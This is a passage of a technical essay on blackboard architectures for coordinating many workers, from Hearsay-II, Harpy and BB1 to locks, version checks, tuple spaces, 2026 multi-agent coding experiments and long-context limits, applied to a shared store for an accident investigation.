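The first complete version of the system, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The September version did far better with a vocabulary four times as large. But the team had replaced nearly all the knowledge sources in between, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new order at the lower levels.

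### Harpy, which had no blackboard

Carnegie Mellon built a second program, Harpy, for the same task. It started from the same kind of segments and used the same grammar, but it had no scheduler and no separate specialists. Before anyone spoke, a compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciations of all the words, and rules for how sounds change where words meet. This produced a single network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence spelled out in sounds. Building the network took 13 hours of computing.

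To recognize a sentence, Harpy goes through the segments from left to right and keeps a score for each path that is still possible. After each segment, it drops the paths that are more than a set amount behind the best one, so it keeps more paths when the scores are close. It typically has to compare only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

In the official tests of September 1976, Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences and used 28 million computer instructions per second of speech, while Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% and used 85 million. A sentence counted as misunderstood only if it led to the wrong database query, so a system could get a word wrong without penalty if the query was still right. Three months later, a slightly improved Hearsay-II used 60 million instructions and still misunderstood 9%. The difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in speed, because Hearsay-II's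 official score came from only 22 sentences by one speaker, of which it misunderstood two. Still, Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets set by the program's sponsor, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

Erman and colleagues offer three explanations for Harpy's higher accuracy. Each step took little computation, so Harpy could keep following a path with several poor matches in it, while Hearsay-II had to give up on weak candidates sooner and sometimes discarded the right one. Harpy also had better rules for the sounds between words. They describe this as an accident of history, since Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. Finally, the team had tested and tuned Harpy much more, partly because its test runs took less computation and partly because its design had settled earlier.

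Only the first explanation concerns the blackboard itself, but it is serious. Deliberating about every step takes resources that a simpler program can use to examine more possibilities. Erman and colleagues accepted that once people know a satisfactory procedure for a problem, they should compile it and run it directly. But they expected Harpy's approach to have difficulty with kinds of knowledge that don't fit into one network.

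Listing every person named in the accident report needs no blackboard, because somebody can write down the whole procedure beforehand. The case for a blackboard is fairly clear when the task is to connect a maintenance note to an alarm, since nobody could have specified that connection before reading both.

### What to keep off the blackboard

The builders of Hearsay-II at first put too much on the blackboard. Erman and colleagues write that attempts to make specialists do their internal work there either failed completely or slowed the system intolerably. The clearest case is the parser, which in an early version wrote each partial analysis of a phrase on the blackboard. It ran about a hundred times faster after its author gave it a private data structure suited to parsing.

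Word checking changed in a similar way. An early knowledge source assembled the evidence for a word piece by piece on the blackboard, which took between ten and a hundred actions. Its replacement did the whole check privately and posted the outcome. The prediction program could propose several hundred words after a single phrase, of which perhaps 20 would survive, so it attached them to the phrase as a list instead of creating an entry for each. Keeping intermediate steps off the blackboard makes the work harder to review. A reviewer can see that the parser accepted a phrase but not how it did so, and has to run the parser again if they doubt the result.

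The blackboard also held too little information about how entries fit together. An entry recorded facts about itself, and programs had to trace its links to find out what it was part of. In the early version, a phrase might rest on one word that a program had checked fully, one that it had checked partly and one that it had not checked. The queue would contain a task for each missing check, but the scheduler had no easy way to determine that they all concerned the same phrase, or how much the phrase would gain from each. The blackboard also had only a very limited way to record what kind of work programs had already done on a group of entries.

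Erman and Lesser also found it awkward to post requests such as "somebody should look for more words here", because a blackboard entry is a statement of what may be true. In the final version, two supervising knowledge sources posted special goal entries that set how many candidates other programs should produce, and raised the number if the search stalled.

### BB1, which recorded its plans

Hearsay-II's scheduler chose between actions mostly by calculating a number for each. Balzer, Erman and colleagues (1980), in *Hearsay-III*, argued that scheduling was hard enough to justify a separate blackboard. Their successor system, Hearsay-III, put every pending action on a second, scheduling blackboard, where special knowledge sources could compare them and assign priorities. At the time, they had tried the system only on two small puzzles.

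Hearsay-III also had choice sets, entries that stand for decisions nobody has made yet. A choice set lists the alternatives, and other entries can build on it before anyone chooses. In the accident investigation, a choice set could mark the order of the alarm and the valve as undecided, and a worker could write an account of the later events that builds on it.

BB1, developed in the mid-1980s by the Stanford computer scientist Barbara Hayes-Roth, took the idea of a separate blackboard further. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes two blackboards, one for partial solutions to the problem and one for the current plan. The plan consists of broad strategies and narrower "focuses", each of which favors a certain kind of action. Knowledge sources write to both blackboards, and the scheduler rates every pending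 action against the focuses currently in force. Changing the plan is therefore an action like any other, and the change is recorded on the blackboard.

One example is PROTEAN, a BB1 program that works out the three-dimensional shape of proteins. It places pieces of a protein, such as helices, relative to one another so that they satisfy constraints from biochemistry. At cycle 27 of one run, the pending action with the highest priority, 196, would have fitted helices 2 and 3 to each other. The program could not run it because helix 3 had no position yet, so it ran an action with a priority of 92, which positioned helix 2.

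Over the next two cycles, the system added two focuses to its plan. One was to narrow down the possible locations of helix 2, which turned out to have too many to manage. The other was to take any action that would position helix 3, because the blocked action needed that position. At cycle 30 the scheduler chose to position helix 3, which fulfilled the second focus, and a control program switched that focus off. Two cycles later the scheduler narrowed the locations of helix 2, and at cycle 34 it ran the action that had been blocked.

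A reviewer can find on the control blackboard why the program turned to helix 3 at cycle 30, including which blocked action prompted it. Hayes-Roth, Johnson and colleagues (1986), in *Application of the BB1 blackboard control architecture to arrangement-assembly tasks*, say that a BB1 system can explain its actions in terms of its strategy. In Hearsay-II, the links on the blackboard would show what a conclusion rested on, but a reviewer would have to reconstruct the priorities at that moment to learn why the system had pursued it and neglected a rival. With the control blackboard, a reviewer can see the strategy and challenge it, though the record doesn't show that the strategy was a good one.

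Planning on a blackboard takes time. In the PROTEAN run, eight of the first nine cycles were spent setting up the plan and only one working on the protein. In *Computational Costs Versus Benefits of Control Reasoning*, Garvey, Cornelius and Hayes-Roth (1987) varied how much PROTEAN knew about control and compared how long it took in total to solve problems. They concluded that the planning was useful. Johnson and Hayes-Roth cite this as evidence that planning saves more time than it takes, though the evidence covers only one application and comes from the people who built the system.

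### A store for the accident report

The ten workers can use much of this without any special software. Four levels are probably enough for their store: findings, which are claims made on a page; events, with what happened and when; sequences, which put events in order; and accounts of the cause. Each worker still has 500 tokens a round, but it divides them into short entries with one claim each, such as ten entries of 50 tokens.

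Suppose the maintenance note is on page 24, the log's time for the alarm is on page 63, and the record of the valve is on page 68. After two rounds, the store would include these entries:

| Entry | Level | Claim | Rests on | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Finding | The control-room log's clock ran an hour fast | Page 24 | Worker 3, round 1 |
| 31 | Finding | The control-room log puts the alarm at 14:20 | Page 63 | Worker 7, round 1 |
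| 32 | Finding | A record made with a correct clock puts the valve's closing at 13:50 | Page 68 | Worker 7, round 1 |
| 33 | Event | The alarm sounded at 14:20 | 31 | Worker 7, round 1 |
| 34 | Event | The valve closed at 13:50 | 32 | Worker 7, round 1 |
| 35 | Sequence | The valve closed before the alarm | 33, 34 | Worker 7, round 1 |
| 48 | Event | The alarm sounded at 13:20 | 31, 12 | Worker 7, round 2 |
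| 49 | Sequence | The alarm came before the valve closed | 48, 34 | Worker 7, round 2 |

Entries 33 and 48 conflict, as do 35 and 49, and all four stay in the store. Entry 31 needs no correction, because the log does show 14:20. This is a good reason to keep findings and events at separate levels. If worker 7 had written only "alarm at 14:20", nobody could tell whether it was reporting what was in the log or claiming that the time was correct.

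Entries in the investigation's store need the name of the event as their address, so that two entries giving the same event different times count as rivals. Hearsay-II could treat two words at the same time as rivals because, in speech, the time of a sound is known and the word is in doubt. In the investigation, people know there was an alarm but are unsure when it sounded. The two entries for it are an hour apart, so comparing entries by time would miss the conflict.

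The support links can also help with a problem raised when the blackboard was introduced. Worker 7 can't write a condition about a faulty clock it doesn't know about. But it can use the general condition "any new finding about a document that my entries rest on", which the parent could give to all ten workers at the start. When worker 3 posts entry 12, the monitor finds that entries 33 and 35 depend on the control-room log and adds a task for worker 7 to recheck them. This works only if both workers use the same name for the log. If worker 3 had written "the panel clock was fast", the monitor would have missed the connection, so the parent should hand out a list of document names with the pages.

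The first round needs no scheduler. Every worker reads all ten of its pages, even the dull ones, because nobody can yet judge the importance of a single finding, just as with a single word in Hearsay-II. If findings were ranked this early, a maintenance note about a clock would probably rank low. Order matters in the three remaining rounds, when the ten workers have 30 turns left. The parent, a simple program or a language model can then choose a task for each worker. A reasonable first guide is the number of entries that depend on a doubtful finding. If nine entries depend on the log's times and one depends on the spelling of a contractor's name, a worker should check the clock before the spelling.

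Workers keep their rough notes private, as Hearsay-II's parser eventually did, and post results with the pages that support them. An entry should also list the checks already made, for example "compared with the gate records, round 2". Then the scheduler won't assign the same check to two workers, and a reader can tell a tested sequence from one that only looks tidy.

The plan has its own short page. For the second round it might read: "Correct all times taken from the control-room log before building further sequences. Reason: entry 12. Ends when every entry that relies on the log has been rechecked." Workers also post requests there. If worker 3 had written only that the clock was "an hour off", worker 7 could post "Was the log's clock fast or slow?", and the scheduler could assign that question to worker 3 as its next task.

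Tasks that never reached the front of the queue should also stay on the page. In the run on "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the scheduler never extended "Shaw and Marvin", and that did no harm. But in an accident investigation, a reviewer would want to know that someone proposed checking the valve's service history and that nobody did.

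## Letting many workers write at once

In the accident investigation, all ten workers read the store at the start of a round and write to it at the end. None can see what the others are about to write, so two changes that are each sensible can together leave the store wrong.

### How simultaneous writing goes wrong

Suppose the store also has a page called "Order of events" that everybody edits. It lists the valve closing at 13:50 and the alarm sounding at 14:20. Workers 3 and 7 open the same version. Worker 7 changes the alarm to 13:20, while worker 3 adds that a pump stopped at 13:35. Worker 7 saves first. Worker 3 then saves its copy, which includes the pump but still has the alarm at 14:20, so worker 7's correction disappears. Neither worker gets an error message. Programmers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four language-model agents wrote to one shared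 item, with the last write replacing the others. The agents silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials.

A worker can also act on stale data, even if nobody overwrites anything. Before correcting the alarm time, worker 7 searches the store for entries that rely on the old time and finds only its own. Meanwhile, worker 3 has read the old order of events and posts a separate entry that attributes the alarm to the valve closing. Worker 7 then saves its correction. The two entries contradict each other, and both workers treat their work as finished.

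In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the same sequence with two agents managing a cluster of online services. One agent had to find every service running a faulty software version and restore the correct version. The other had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, matching the original. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. The second read the original's version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and the first repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and would have received live traffic at the next release.

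Duplicated work is less dangerous. Workers 3 and 7 both see the request "compare the log with the gate records" and spend a round on it, so the investigation wastes one worker's round.

All these cases fail database designers' test of serializability, under which a result is acceptable only if the workers could have produced it by taking turns in some order. Worker 7's search would have found the entry about the valve if worker 3 had gone first, and worker 3 would have read the corrected order if worker 7 had gone first. Making the workers take turns would pass the test, but it would remove most of the benefit of having ten of them.

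### Locks and claims

With a lock, worker 7 reserves "Order of events" before reading it and releases it after saving. Worker 3 waits, then adds the pump to the corrected version. This prevents the lost update, but a lock on existing entries wouldn't have stopped the contradiction, because worker 3's entry did not exist when worker 7 searched for it. *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving* (Fennell and Lesser, 1975) describes a stronger kind of lock in Hearsay-II, the speech-understanding program. A region lock covered a rectangle of the blackboard, defined by level and stretch of time, and stopped other programs from creating entries there.

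Locks can also bring work to a halt. Suppose worker 3 has locked "Order of events" and needs a page called "Causes", while worker 7 has locked "Causes" and needs "Order of events". Each will wait forever for the other, which is called a deadlock. Hearsay-II could avoid this by having a program request all its locks together, which the system granted in a fixed order. But the program had to know beforehand what it would need, and Fennell and Lesser found this difficult on a blackboard, where one entry leads to another. A program could lock a large area to be safe, but that would hold up other programs.

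For tasks, a worker can take the item out of the store altogether. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, made this the basis of Linda, a small set of operations for parallel programs that he developed in the 1980s. Linda's shared store is a tuple space, and a tuple is a short list of values, such as ("check", "gate records", 35). Edwards-Alexander (2026), in *An Accidental Blackboard*, describes tuple spaces as a more formal development of the blackboard. The main operations are:

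- "out", which adds a tuple to the space;
- "rd", which copies a tuple that matches a pattern and leaves the original there;
- "in", which finds a matching tuple, removes it and returns it to the worker, all in one indivisible step.

If workers 3 and 7 both ask to take a tuple beginning with "check", only one of them can get any given tuple. The other gets a different match or waits until somebody adds one. To change a tuple, a worker takes it out and puts back a new one. Nobody can read the old values in between, so no update gets lost.

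If a worker takes a task out of the store and then fails, the task is lost. It is safer to leave the task in the store and put a claim beside it, with the worker's name and a deadline. Then only the claiming has to be indivisible. In course slides from UT Austin, a worker claims a task by creating a directory for it. The operating system lets only one worker create the directory, so a second worker's attempt fails and that worker picks another task.

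### Checking versions when writing

A version check lets everyone keep working and looks for conflicts only when somebody saves. The page "Order of events" is at version 1 when workers 3 and 7 open it. Worker 7 saves first, and the page becomes version 2. When worker 3 tries to save its changes to version 1, the store rejects the save, and worker 3 adds the pump to version 2 instead. The check and the save have to be one indivisible step, but that step takes a fraction of a second, while a lock can last for a worker's whole turn.

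Checking only the page that a worker is saving wouldn't catch decisions based on other pages that have since changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system for coding agents that checks the versions of all the files an agent has read. If any of them has changed, STORM rejects the write, returns the current text of the target file and lists any other files that have changed. It then briefly reserves the target file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep causing each other's writes to be rejected. In the accident store, worker 7's search would have to count as something it had read, or the check would miss a new entry that changes the search result.

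Hearsay-II had an early version of this called tagging. A program marked the data it relied on and kept working, and the system sent it a message if another program changed that data. Before writing, the program briefly took exclusive access and checked for any such message.

Databases often respond to a failed check by discarding the work and starting again. This loses little when the work took a few milliseconds, but an agent may lose several minutes of reasoning. Agents also tend to read far more than they use, so many of the changes that trigger a restart are irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues compared the alternatives on ten pairs of tasks, chosen so that the two agents would conflict, and ran each pair ten times with each method.

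| Method | Average speed on the ten pairs (taking turns = 1) | Time for the trial-copy case | Correct result in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Version check, then a full restart | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| Notification and repair | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. With locks, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average, because both read widely at first and then each tried to change something the other had locked. Restarting used 1.83 times as many tokens as taking turns.

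The last row shows the method Lyu and colleagues propose. The system decides at the start which agent counts as earlier. When the earlier agent changes something the later one has read, the system notifies the later agent, which judges whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. In the trial-copy case, the second agent corrected the software version with one command and kept everything else. In 5 of the 100 runs, the agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance.

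The system may also have to undo writes that were applied in the wrong order, so each tool needs a way to reverse its effects. The system delays actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, until all the earlier agents have finished. The differences between methods would be smaller for workers who rarely work on the same material.

Version checks and notifications both depend on knowing what a worker has read. S-Bus tracks reads that pass through its own interface, and Lyu and colleagues report that it missed 74% of all reads on one coding workload. A worker may also rely on a time it read in an earlier round without opening the entry again, so the store has to keep a record of earlier reads to detect that reliance.

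### Adding entries and merging copies

The accident store prevents lost updates among its ordinary entries because workers add entries and never replace them. A worker can still build on an outdated entry, but a program can later use the support links to find what was built on it.

Programs running in parallel may create several entries for the same object, as Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues point out in *Expert Systems on Multiprocessor Architectures* (1991). If worker 3 adds an event as "alarm" and worker 7 adds the same event as "warning siren", later workers may count two alarms. A worker should therefore claim an event's name before adding the event, just as it would claim a task.

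Another option is to give every worker its own copy of the store and merge the copies afterwards. Programmers usually do this with git, a program that records versions of files. If two people changed different lines, git keeps both changes. If they changed the same line, someone has to choose. This works well for ten lists of names. But git would also merge, without warning, worker 7's new alarm time and worker 3's claim that the valve set off the alarm, even if the two conflict, because they are on different lines.

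Liu and colleagues compared separate copies with a shared workspace on a benchmark of 16 software libraries, for which agents had to write code that passed the libraries' tests. Both arrangements used up to four coding agents and a manager. The scores are the average percentage of each library's tests that passed:

| Model | One agent alone | Separate copies, merged later | Shared workspace with version checks |
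|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

The shared workspace beat separate copies with all three models, but it beat a single agent with only one. It came first with all three when Liu and colleagues pooled the tests, which gives large libraries more weight. So sharing seems most useful on large projects whose files depend on each other, and on a small project it may be better not to divide the work.

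### Hearsay-II on several processors

Fennell and Lesser wanted to know how much faster Hearsay-II would run if many of its knowledge sources could work at once. They modified the program to simulate a machine with several processors and gave it one spoken sentence. They used eight knowledge sources, all working on the lower levels of the blackboard.

| Processors | Reported speed-up | Time taken | Speed-up calculated from the time taken |
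|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,076 seconds | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 634 seconds | 1.70 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 389 seconds | 2.77 |
| 8 | 4.36 | 350 seconds | 3.07 |
| 16 | 4.20 | 351 seconds | 3.07 |

The reported figures measure how busy the processors were, so they overstate the gain. Total busy time was about 40% higher with eight processors than with one, for equivalent results. Part of the extra work came from conditions that ran before all their data had arrived and had to run again. The system ran conditions 82 times with one processor and 213 times with eight.

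The system spent about half of its execution time on the overhead of parallel work, including locking, starting and ending processes, and notifying each program of changes. Fennell and Lesser note that it needed a speed-up of two just to make up for this overhead.

Speed-up leveled off mainly because of the region locks. At most 6% of lock requests made a program wait, but those waits were long. A knowledge source typically locked everything it might need at the start and released it only at the end, so a program that had to wait often waited for another's entire run. With 16 processors, each run made about 27 lock requests, of which 5.3% led to a wait averaging 1.9 seconds. A program that took about two seconds to run therefore spent about 2.7 seconds waiting. At one moment in the simulation, one program's locks were holding up six others.

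The knowledge sources locked so much because they weren't written to handle interruption, and Fennell and Lesser had to add the protection afterwards. Region locks were the easiest to add and took the least processing, but caused the most waiting. Tagging caused the least waiting but was the hardest to add, particularly to programs that explored a path and then backed out of it, because they had to remove their tags as they backed out.

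Another run, with 32 processors and no locks, had a speed-up of about 12, but it also received the whole sentence at once instead of from left to right, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the locks. Two runs with a ninth knowledge source are a closer comparison because both received the whole sentence at once. The run with locks and 16 processors kept the equivalent of 5.60 processors fully busy, and the run with no locks and 32 processors kept 14.72 busy. Feeding the sentence from left to right mattered much less, lowering the figure with locks only from 5.60 to 5.28. The runs without locks show how much parallel work was available, but they had no protection against the hazards the locks were meant to prevent.

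### The scheduler as a bottleneck

Cage and Poligon, two blackboard systems developed at Stanford in the 1980s, ran into a different limit. Feigenbaum and colleagues report experiments in which both tracked aircraft from their radar signals, again on simulated processors. Cage kept a central scheduler. In its simplest parallel mode, the scheduler started a batch of knowledge sources and waited for all of them to finish before starting the next. In this mode, Cage ran only 2.03 times as fast with 16 processors as with one.

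The scheduler took up slightly less than half of each cycle, and nothing else could run during that time. If a share s of the work has to happen one step at a time, the speed-up with N processors is at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which can never exceed 1/s. When s is one half, the limit is 2, however many processors there are. A parent that assigns every task by hand is in the same position. If choosing a task takes it a minute and doing the task takes a worker ten, the parent can keep ten workers busy, and an eleventh adds nothing.

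Cage did better when it started new work as soon as any knowledge source finished. Speed-up rose to 3.89 on eight processors, though this test also used smoother input data. Running the individual rules inside each knowledge source in parallel gave a speed-up of 4.12 on eight processors and 5.6 on sixteen. On four processors, this made the system slower, because starting a process for a small rule took about as much work as starting one for a whole knowledge source.

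Poligon removed the scheduler. It was designed to give each blackboard entry its own processor and memory, and a change to an entry directly triggered the rules attached to it. Poligon could take in a new batch of radar reports every few milliseconds, while Cage at that stage needed about 120 milliseconds. The two ran on different simulated hardware, so the scheduler doesn't account for the whole difference. Without the scheduler, Poligon also had no overall view of the problem. Different runs could give different answers, and a solution wasn't guaranteed. The designers responded by having each entry evaluate its own results and pass one on only if it improved on the last.

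In *Effects of Parallelism on Blackboard System Scheduling*, Decker, Garvey and colleagues (1991) kept the scheduler and gave it information about how the system's goals were related. This made the processors busier and reduced total running time.

### Coding agents in 2026

Teams of coding agents have run into the same problems. Edwards-Alexander describes four days in which ten engineers at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, used many agents to build a system that helps airlines recover from disruptions. The agents kept their plans in the same repository as the code and tied each plan to numbered sections of a common specification. To catch errors early, the engineers told the agents to continually save their work to the shared repository and pull in everyone else's.

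One agent was writing a component to check whether a recovery plan broke any rules. Another was writing the search for recovery plans, which depended on that component. Both agents' plans recorded where the two pieces would have to join. When one agent marked a line as in progress, the other left it alone. Once the line was finished, the other agent could see that it was free to continue and could read notes on how the first had done the work. Nobody had designed this behavior, but the engineers noticed it and started to use it, for example by telling an agent to watch for another team member's cost model and connect it when it arrived.

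The constant updates overloaded the automatic checks that ran on each change. The engineers then had the agents share only larger, finished pieces of work, so the agents no longer got steady updates on each other's progress. Edwards-Alexander doubts he could reliably prompt agents to coordinate this way again. He is now building a separate blackboard so that agents can share updates without triggering the checks.

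Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had less success with a shared file. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal rank that used the file to see what others were doing and to claim tasks. A lock was meant to keep two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long, never released it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* gives the throughput as that of one to three agents.

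Replacing the lock with a version check made the system more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project. Cursor then separated the roles. In the final design, planners divide up the project and create tasks, and each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers. The worker returns a report with any findings and concerns to the planner that requested the task. The system ran for a week with several hundred agents and peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour.

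Cursor also removed an agent that had checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors was just as damaging, because one small mistake stopped the whole system and many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor instead tolerated a small, steady number of errors and suggests fixing them before release.

Cursor's workers still share a codebase, but they have gone back to sending news through the parent. This is evidence against having twenty equal workers manage their own assignments through a locked file. It is weaker evidence about sharing findings, which was not the file's main purpose.

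Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents, with no planner, wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. The agents wrote 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

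The claim files prevented duplicated work while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. They stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was in effect one enormous task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle a random selection of the files and leaving the rest to the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved the new compiler's files, and narrowing those down let different agents work on different bugs.

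### Choosing a remedy for each kind of entry

The accident store can use different remedies for different entries.

| Entry | Remedy | What stays in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, events and sequences | Add a new entry and never overwrite | Every claim, including the ones that later entries contradict |
| Tasks and requests | Claim the task in one indivisible step | Who took the task and when, if the claim is itself an entry |
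| The plan and the "Order of events" page | Check the versions of everything the writer has read | Every accepted version, if the store keeps them, but no refused ones |
| A change that several entries must share, such as a new name for a document | Lock those entries briefly | The finished change, but not who had to wait |
| Chapters of the final report | Separate copies, which an editor merges | The drafts and the merged text, but not the editor's reasons |

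Whichever remedy a designer chooses, workers should do their reading and thinking before they take a lock. In Hearsay-II, a wait lasted about two seconds because programs held their locks while they worked. A language-model agent that held a lock while it worked could block other agents for minutes.

Claims should stay in the store after the task is finished. In Linda, a tuple leaves no trace once a worker takes it out, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether anyone had asked for the gate records. In Carlini's project, the claim files are part of the git history, so anyone can see which tasks the agents took and when.

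Refused writes are worth keeping too. If the store refuses worker 3's entry about the valve, the refusal shows that worker 3 was reasoning from the old timeline, so its other entries from that round may need review. The store needs a list of the versions worker 3 had read to make this check. Saving that list with each accepted entry takes very little space and lets a reviewer see what the worker had read as well as the sources it cited.

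## Keeping the store readable for workers with little time

Worker 7 may run out of time before it reaches the entry about the clock, even if every entry in the accident store is correct and no update gets lost. The text in the store grows faster than one might expect.

Suppose that k workers each write m tokens in each of r rounds, and that each worker reads the whole store at the start of every round. At the start of round t, the store contains the output of t − 1 earlier rounds, or k·m·(t − 1) tokens, and all k workers read it. Adding up the rounds gives

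k²·m·(0 + 1 + … + (r − 1)) = k²·m·r(r − 1)/2.

If ten workers each write 500 tokens a round for four rounds, and each rereads all earlier entries every round, together they read 100 × 500 × 6 = 300,000 tokens. In the last round, each worker has 15,000 tokens to read, or about 11,250 words, which would take a person 45 minutes at 250 words a minute. Workers who remember earlier rounds can read only the new entries, which halves the total to 150,000. But many language-model agents can't do this because they start each piece of work with no memory of the last one.

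If each worker reads only the entries of the two siblings whose work affects its own, the total is 10 × 2 × 500 × 6 = 60,000 tokens. The total is the same whether the siblings send this text as messages or the worker opens it in the store, so the saving comes from selecting what each worker reads. A store shifts that selection from the sender to the reader or an index, and making the selection also takes some reading.

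If each worker divides its 500 tokens into ten entries with ten-token titles, the titles make up a fifth of the store. Having every worker read all the titles each round adds 60,000 tokens and brings the total to 120,000, which works well for ten workers. With 100 workers, reading the titles alone would take 6 million tokens, compared with 600,000 for reading two siblings and 30 million for reading everything. The number of title tokens read grows with the square of the number of workers, so a large group needs some way to avoid reading most of the list.

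### The relay experiment

Ought tested how people cope with a shared record when they have very little time. From September to November 2018, volunteers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems solved by writing programs. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a Google document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this work, took over both. The relay ended when somebody computed the correct answer.

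By Ought's count, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total. A later count gives 103 people and 48 hours. Participants solved four problems, or 10%. Only 25 problems received at least five attempts, so people barely worked on some of the others.

The organizers expected one player working alone to need between 20 and 90 minutes for each problem. The relay players together spent an average of 70 minutes per problem and left 36 unsolved. On one problem, players built on each other's work and found the answer after three attempts. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. It failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that no player found in their ten minutes.

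One player later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, the player spent the full ten minutes reading the problem and the notes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was possible in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem.

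Ought lists some habits that seemed to help. Players spent part of their turn simplifying the notes for the next person, wrote tests for parts of the solution, and kept a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start. Some also labeled their notes or struck them through, so that later players could decide what to skip.

The organizers thought relay work was probably less efficient than working alone for inexperienced players on these puzzles, but they had not rigorously compared the two, and practice might have helped. They also couldn't tell whether the failures came from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, which made it harder to judge the effect of dividing the work. The player's account is better evidence about the notes, because it describes how a full record used up the time the player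 needed for the problem.

In separate experiments, Ought gave people 90 seconds for each small piece of a reading-comprehension question. The time limit made them frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. The accident store could likewise limit how many tokens each worker reads.

### What long inputs do to language models

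The whole accident store would fit easily into the context window of a current language model, which is the most text the model can process at once. The best models can also find a stated fact in far longer inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on a retrieval test with eight planted items for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% for inputs of up to a million. The previous model scored 91.5% and 73.8%. As recently as 2025, *Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, found that 18 models became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

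Worker 7 needs to find facts and also work out the current order of events after several corrections, and models are much worse at the second task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) calls it state tracking. One of its tests describes balls under cups, then a long series of swaps, and asks where the balls end up. The researchers tested 30 models on state tracking and on learning patterns from many examples. Performance fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, although the models remained good at recall. At 512,000 tokens, leading models often did no better than simple baselines on three of the state-tracking tasks. The models were told not to use code, although code would help a working agent with some of these tasks. Still, a store shouldn't make every reader work out the current timeline from a history of corrections.

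Old entries can also interfere with recall. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked small models for the code. In one model, unrelated text barely lowered accuracy, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to 11–21%. In shorter texts, five models were right 97–100% of the time when the text gave only one code for the river, and 25–52% when it gave more than one.

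The likely reason is how a model distributes its attention. Each piece of text gets a score s for its relevance to what the model is doing, and the share of attention on the evidence is

a = e^(s of the evidence) / sum of e^s over all the text.

If the evidence scores 10 and each of 1,000 unrelated tokens scores 0, the evidence gets 22,000 / 23,000, or 96%, of the attention, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Adding one rival that also scores 10 reduces this to 49%. Real models compute many such distributions at once, but Liu found that the measured attention on the evidence predicted errors far better than length did. This finding is a correlation from one artificial task, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

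*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports losses of 13.9% to 85% on mathematics, question answering and coding as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Some of its evidence comes from tests that hid the extra text from the model but kept the gap it occupied. Liu repeated this in the retrieval task and found that hidden filler reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did no harm when the model could see it. The hiding itself may therefore cause much of the damage, though Liu accepts that length could still impair reasoning.

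The risk in the accident store is that it deliberately keeps conflicting entries, such as the old alarm time in entry 33 and the corrected one in entry 48. A reviewer needs both, but a worker who only needs the alarm time is better off seeing just entry 48. The store should therefore keep the full record separate from what it shows workers by default. The position of an entry also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, made the least use of evidence near the middle of inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a length the store would reach by the last round.

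### Summaries at several levels

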